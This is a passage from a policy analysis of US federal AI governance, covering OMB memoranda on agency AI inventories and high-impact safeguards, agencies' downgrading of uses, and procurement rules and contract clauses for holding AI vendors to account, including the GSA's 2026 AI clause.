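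If the exemption applies to whole systems, using the facial recognition system for intelligence could exempt it from M-24-10 entirely. A visa applicant it misidentified would then have none of the memorandum's protections. EPIC wanted the exemption to depend on the use, so that the safeguards would apply to a consular officer's search but not to a National Security Agency search of the same database. EPIC also asked OMB to state that the memorandum covered such dual-use systems and to make agencies justify each exemption.

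OMB said it had no choice but to exclude AI used as a component of a national security system, because President Biden's order had left that AI out of this guidance and assigned it to a separate national security memorandum. The Advancing American AI Act imposed no requirements on the intelligence agencies, and other laws already limited which systems could count as national security systems.

That answers commenters who wanted the exemption removed better than it answers EPIC, which accepted the exemption but asked for a narrow reading. OMB's wording slightly favors EPIC's reading, because it excludes AI "when it is being used" in a national security system and applies the memorandum to AI functions rather than to entire information systems. But OMB did not say how to treat a shared database, so agencies could still choose the broader reading.

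The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later changed how it classified its use of the same database, which is a different loophole from the one EPIC had identified. DHS lists the use in its public inventory as "Consular Consolidated Database." Immigration officers use it when they screen visa applications, with facial recognition to detect fraud. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS downgraded the use from high-impact in July 2026. DHS explained that the tool was an advanced search function and that its output was not a principal basis for any decision.

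### The 2025 letters and the new reporting rules

When Trump ordered OMB to revise M-24-10, two coalitions wrote to OMB's director on the same day, 6 March 2025. EPIC signed the letter from the ACLU (2025), which asked OMB to keep both the inventories and the minimum practices. It did not sign the letter from the Federation of American Scientists (2025), which focused on keeping the inventories at their existing level of detail. (One signatory of that second letter, the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, has the same initials.)

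The ACLU argues in its letter that federal law requires both sets of provisions. It is clearly right about the inventories, since Congress told each agency to "prepare and maintain" one. Its argument is less convincing for the minimum practices, because the AI in Government Act's general instruction to guard against bias falls short of requiring the specific list in M-24-10.

OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, kept the annual inventories and compliance plans. The letters may have helped, but the statutes left OMB little choice. The detailed rules in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) are stricter than the administration's language about bureaucracy might suggest. Agencies must "err on the side of inclusion" and may not withhold a use to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. If they can't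 release some details, they must publish the rest, an answer OMB could have given EPIC in 2024.

The 2025 form covers only part of EPIC's list. It includes the classification and the vendor's name, and agencies must post summaries of waivers separately. For deployed high-impact uses, the form adds nine questions about safeguards, most of them multiple choice. An agency reports whether it has tested the system and completed an impact assessment, but it does not have to include the test results, the assessment, contracts, or incident reports.

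OMB also lets agencies report twenty common uses of commercial AI collectively, provided they are not high-impact. One is "generating first drafts of documents, briefing, or communication materials". An agency that bought a notice generator off the shelf could plausibly report it under that category, in which case the public would see only an entry about drafting.

### What the newest inventories show

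OMB published the combined 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 1,818 are deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105% since 2024, while Brookings reports 69%. The Brookings figure is fairer because GovExec starts from the first 2024 count of 1,757, which omitted several agencies.

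Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research uses (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the total. In the 2024 inventory, the 351 uses in the older categories made up 16.5%. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies classified about 85% of the previously flagged ones as high-impact. They downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Across the whole inventory, agencies listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but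 determined not to be. Some of those judgments may be correct, but the number is large compared with the handful of waivers.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk management. An agency that left a field empty may still have applied the safeguard, and some agencies filled in their fields around the April 2026 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, completed all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that it had not finished the independent review. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update when FedScoop checked in April.

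When DHS updated its inventory in July, Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also deleted its safeguard entries for a license plate reader and moved the tool back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices. DHS had reported the reader as operational since September 2025. OMB had told agencies to stop using noncompliant high-impact AI by 3 April, but FedScoop mentioned no penalty for any agency in its reports on the deadline and the DHS update. EPIC had predicted roughly this outcome for rules without consequences.

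Independent audits could check what agencies report. In a December 2023 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to correct or complete theirs. GAO compared the entries with federal reporting requirements, so its audit is good evidence of poor records but little evidence of how well the AI worked. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, could examine individual systems more closely, and M-24-10 did not change their existing powers.

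Without such audits, readers can learn little about harm from the counts. One entry may cover a tool used by ten employees or one that screens millions of travelers, and a "yes" under testing could mean a careful trial or a quick check. Brookings notes that the data also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency. The Justice Department acknowledges that its public inventory is incomplete because it withholds some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

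Inventories can also come too late to help the people affected. ICE's previous inventory listed a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but its July update gave the tool's start date as June 2025. In *AI Use by the US Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that agencies take public comments and respond to them in substance before they begin sensitive uses of AI. Under that rule, ICE would have had to disclose the translation tool before using it in any interview.

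## How purchasing rules and contracts can hold vendors to account

An agency can report honestly on an AI system only if it knows how the system works, and the vendor of a purchased system usually holds that knowledge. In April 2024, EPIC and the Brennan Center told OMB that few vendors give agencies the information they need to test a system, audit it or write an AI impact assessment. When a system fails, the agency often has to wait for the vendor to report the fault and fix it. The contract can also bar the agency from disclosing what it finds or correcting errors itself. A contract signed years earlier may therefore prevent an agency from following OMB's rules.

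The groups were answering OMB's *Request for Information* (2024). Among its ten questions, OMB asked what code, data and documentation vendors might hand over, and whether a standard contract clause was the best way to get them. (OMB wanted no more than eight pages. The six groups sent nine.)

### Clauses from state contracts

In December 2023, EPIC asked OMB to give agencies sample contract language on control of data, vendor reporting, and retiring a system or transferring it to the agency. EPIC looked for examples in the 621 state contracts used in Fergusson's study. Few had strong data protection, only a few required audits, and EPIC found no language on retirement and transfer.

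EPIC's model for data control is a contract between the Illinois unemployment agency and Pondera Solutions, a Thomson Reuters subsidiary. The contract gives the state "sole and exclusive ownership" of everything Pondera creates under it, which EPIC reads as including AI models and inferences drawn from state data. The clause probably doesn't cover software that Pondera had already built, and the parties can agree otherwise in writing. In the District of Columbia, Pondera obtained the exclusive right to maintain and operate its system. The two provisions cover different things, but they suggest that a vendor will accept quite different terms depending on what the buyer asks for.

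EPIC supports its warning about data with a contract for Aisera's software. The contract's privacy terms don't restrict what Aisera does with outputs generated from government data. Aisera could therefore reuse those outputs for other customers, though EPIC doesn't show that it has.

For audits, EPIC points to Michigan's contract with Deloitte, under which a neutral third party holds the source code, the documentation and the programmers' names in escrow. That party can compare the code with the working software and check that the deposit is complete. EPIC writes that this helps ensure independent audits throughout the contract. That is too generous, because the checks happen only if the state requests and pays for them, and software that matches the deposited code can still wrongly flag people for fraud.

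EPIC's footnotes show that the escrow clause comes from the contract for the system that replaced MiDAS, the Michigan system that falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Michigan had paid $47 million for MiDAS and then paid Deloitte $59 million for the new system. EPIC uses those sums to argue for clauses that let an agency retire a system or take it over. The sums don't support that argument well, because Michigan abandoned MiDAS after litigation exposed the false accusations and would have needed a new system whatever the exit terms in its contract. Owning MiDAS would have helped the state little, and much less than proper testing before launch.

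### Whether to buy AI at all

The six groups want agencies to assess their needs before inviting bids. During the market research that the FAR already requires, an agency would consider how the available tools might affect rights and safety, and consult the communities concerned. It would also compare buying AI with building it in-house and with not using AI, and then publish the assessment.

An agency that wanted software to scan social media for threats, for example, would first ask what its existing monitoring had found and what harm it had done. The groups say that there is too little evidence that such programs are useful, that they have led to wrongful arrests and discouraged speech, and that this is reason enough not to buy the software. An agency that disagreed would still have to answer a question the groups leave more open, which is whether AI would make inferences about threats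 more reliable or just add errors. Language software can carry biases against Black, Latino and Muslim communities, which law enforcement already scrutinizes disproportionately.

In December 2023, EPIC told OMB that agencies should not adopt AI "solely for AI's sake". It wanted OMB to delete or rework the instructions in OMB's draft to "remove barriers to the use of AI", and argued that better oversight should come before faster adoption. OMB replied to commenters that it had already told agencies in the draft to decide, based on evidence, whether AI suited a task. It added language about using AI for the public good, but kept the promotion of AI as a core objective because Congress and the president had told it to. It also refused to presume that agencies would do AI work in-house, calling such a rule "impractical and intrusive".

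OMB had a fair point about the text, since M-24-10 requires agencies to explain in an impact assessment why AI is better than the alternatives. But the assessment isn't due until just before the agency uses the system, when it may already have signed a contract and spent much of the money. Few officials will want to conclude at that stage that they didn't need the system. The groups' proposal would have agencies answer the question earlier, while they can still decide against it.

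### From the bids to the renewal

Once an agency decides to buy, the groups want it to make OMB's safeguards a condition of winning the contract. Ideally, they want the FAR amended, but in the meantime they proposed using the version of section 9.104-2 then in force. It let contracting officers (the officials who sign for the government) set "special standards of responsibility" for a class of purchases, and a vendor had to show it met those standards before the award. The Federal Transit Administration, for instance, imposes special testing and manufacturing controls on bus makers.

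This is a clever use of an existing power, though not a perfect fit. A responsibility standard asks whether a company is capable of doing the job, while much of what the groups want to know concerns the product. They would require each bidder to provide:

- its policies for developing, testing and governing AI, and for responding to incidents
- everything the agency needs for an impact assessment, including intended uses, limits, data sources and known risks
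- everything an independent auditor needs, including test results and information on the model's design, security and human oversight

Vendors that reached negotiations would give deeper access, for example by putting source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in escrow. The public would get the same information, except what strictly had to be withheld to protect legitimate trade secrets. The groups don't say who would decide what to withhold.

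For social media monitoring, a bidder would have to disclose how often its software wrongly finds hostility in a post, whether it can detect sarcasm, and how it avoids collecting private data. Agencies would also score bids on risk reduction. A bid might earn credit for including a list of identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", that the software always treats as neutral. The groups still consider sentiment analysis far too inaccurate for police work, however well a bid scores.

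Bidding can also reveal risks that an agency missed. When the FBI invited proposals for a "Social Media Tactical Exploitation Tool", prospective vendors worried that the bureau might have them search for speech protected by the First Amendment, including posts by activist organizations. They also warned that creating generic accounts and analyzing the location of posts would break the platforms' rules. The groups argue that such questions should have led the FBI to seek a review by its Chief AI Officer and civil liberties staff, reconsider whether it needed the tool, and change the solicitation. They say the FBI should not buy the tool if no change could make it constitutional. They don't report how the FBI responded. The case also complicates their account of vendors, because the companies raised the concerns and the risk came from what the FBI wanted, which more vendor disclosure would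 not fix.

Before awarding the contract, the agency would enter the remaining risks in a *risk register*, a shared record of each risk, who must reduce it, and what information that person needs. For a monitoring tool, the register might list consulting independent linguists as the agency's task and switching off sentiment analysis for law enforcement as the vendor's. It would also give the contracting officer a list of terms to negotiate.

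The contract would give the agency access to the system's workings, for audits only, and let it publish summaries of the system's behavior and records of incidents. For older contracts, the groups want agencies to use whatever data rights they have, then negotiate and pay for any missing terms. If an agency still can't tell whether a system complies, it should decline to renew the contract. The agency can do this without the vendor's cooperation, but the threat is credible only if the agency can manage without the system.

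### The case for asking vendors for less

Some commenters who told OMB that documenting training data was infeasible or would expose trade secrets proposed that vendors supply summaries instead. Others wanted the documentation duties to cover only data that the agency itself added, for example when it adapted a vendor's model. OMB rejected the second proposal, which would have left the agency ignorant of most of what shaped the model.

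Cost is a better objection. In its request for information, OMB asked how to attract small businesses and how much access vendors should provide, and those aims conflict. A large contractor can spread the cost of audits and documentation over many sales, while a small company may decide not to bid. Strict disclosure rules could then strengthen the large vendors that EPIC accuses of entrenching themselves. Matching the requirements to the risk of each use would reduce this problem.

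Standard paperwork would help too, and the two sides nearly agree on it. Commenters asked OMB for forms that a vendor could complete once for every agency, and for more use of existing frameworks. The groups also recommend templates, such as model cards, which describe how a model works. EPIC's lawyers were helping the IEEE, an engineering association, draft P3119, a standard for buying AI. OMB agreed to share templates but declined to make its safeguards part of the government's single security approval for cloud services, again because risk depends on context.

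Escrow addresses vendors' fear that competitors will see their code reasonably well. It does little about cost, and a company that builds on someone else's model may have no weights to deposit. Escrow also may not be the most useful form of access. MiDAS treated blank fields as signs of fraud, and a trial on old claims with known outcomes would probably have exposed this fault without anyone reading the code. The groups cite research in which Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that testing only inputs and outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. That is a good reason to want more access to complex models, but agencies could start with input-output tests, which are cheaper.

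### What OMB adopted, softened and dropped

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), five months after the groups wrote. Her successor, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). An official in the federal chief information officer's office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI, according to the White House (2025).

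| Proposal | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before inviting bids | Officials with relevant expertise review planned purchases | A team lists likely risks; the agency judges whether uses may be high-impact |
| Information from vendors | Whatever the agency needs to comply; agencies must consider eight categories | "Sufficient descriptive information" for the impact assessment |
| Independent testing | Vendors of rights- or safety-impacting AI give access and time | Similar terms, for AI contracts generally |
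| Freedom to disclose test results | Contracts must not prohibit it | Contracts must not prohibit *internal* disclosure |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours or a timely period, where practicable | No such term |
| Reuse of agency data | Best practice is to ban training commercial AI on it | Agency processes should ensure such a ban, unless the agency consents |
| Ending a contract | Transfer of knowledge, data and models | Similar, plus criteria for retiring a system, where practicable |
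| Existing contracts | Update those for rights- or safety-impacting AI by 1 December 2024 | Covered only on renewal or extension |

Neither memorandum's main text uses the special responsibility standard or requires a shared risk register or a published needs assessment. Both exempt intelligence agencies and AI bought as part of a national security system. The groups had asked OMB how its rules would apply to a tool used for both domestic intelligence and criminal investigations, as an FBI monitoring tool might be, but neither main text answers the question.

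M-25-22 retains testing, data and exit terms from M-24-18, so Ellen Goodman overstates the change in those areas when she says the new administration "all but erases" the earlier memo. M-25-22 extends some testing terms to AI outside the high-impact category. It also tells agencies to test with their own data, which vendors should not be able to see, so that they can't tune their products to the test. Its criteria for retiring a system come close to the sunset clauses that EPIC could not find in any state contract.

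The lost terms mostly concerned what reaches the public or the people affected. Under M-24-18, agencies were to obtain bias test results where appropriate, and vendors were to help notify people of adverse decisions and handle appeals, but both terms are gone. Because of the word "internally," a contract can now also stop an agency from publishing a bad test result. Without a reporting deadline in the rules, an agency whose contract doesn't set one may again learn of a failure only when the vendor chooses to mention it.

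An agency with an old contract could easily have a duty to test an AI system but no right to the information it needs to do so. M-25-21 required agencies to apply its safeguards to high-impact AI by April 2026, however old the contract was, but M-25-22 provides no new terms for an existing contract until the agency renews it.

Nobody can say how well M-24-18 would have worked, because OMB replaced it eleven days after its general terms began to apply. Those terms covered solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum, so from 23 March 2025.

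### The standard clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, has partly met EPIC's request for ready-made contract language. In March 2026, GSA published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause would override a vendor's own commercial license terms on AI, according to *AI for Government* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This would directly address the imbalance EPIC described, because agencies would no longer have to bargain away each vendor's standard terms.

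GSA narrowed the clause in June. The new draft covered contracts in which a large language model processes government data, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). Its duties also applied to model developers and other companies in the supply chain that never signed the main contract. That is an improvement on most of the state contracts, because the company that sells a tool often didn't build the model inside it.

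Vendors gained a lot in the same draft. GSA dropped a sweeping license to use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", exempted trade secrets from the documentation requirements, and capped what a vendor might owe when an agency retired its system. Agencies would also have to give vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The trade secret exemption is close to what vendors wanted from OMB in 2024. The groups would have let vendors withhold trade secrets from the public, but not from the agency.

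Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting to GSA's revised AI clause in August (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). They disliked its "unbiased AI principles" and the possibility that it would exclude open-source AI. GSA issued the final version around 1 October as a deviation, an authorized departure from the usual purchasing rules that let it act before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had sought (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

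The FAR is changing more slowly. In late October, industry and legal experts were urging the council that writes it to set standards for agencies that use AI to evaluate bids, since no federal purchasing rule covered that use, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The six groups raised a different problem, but a vendor that loses a contract because of a faulty AI score might come to share their interest in disclosure.

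Very low prices could also weaken agencies' position. In August 2025, GSA announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. An agency has little reason to run a careful competition for a product that costs $1. By the time the price rises, its staff may depend on the tool, which would make a threat not to renew much weaker.

GSA wrote the June draft mainly to protect the government's data from vendors, whereas the people in Michigan needed protection from MiDAS itself. The draft would not have covered a fraud detector like MiDAS, which contained no large language model, so a federal agency buying one would have had to negotiate its own terms under M-25-22.
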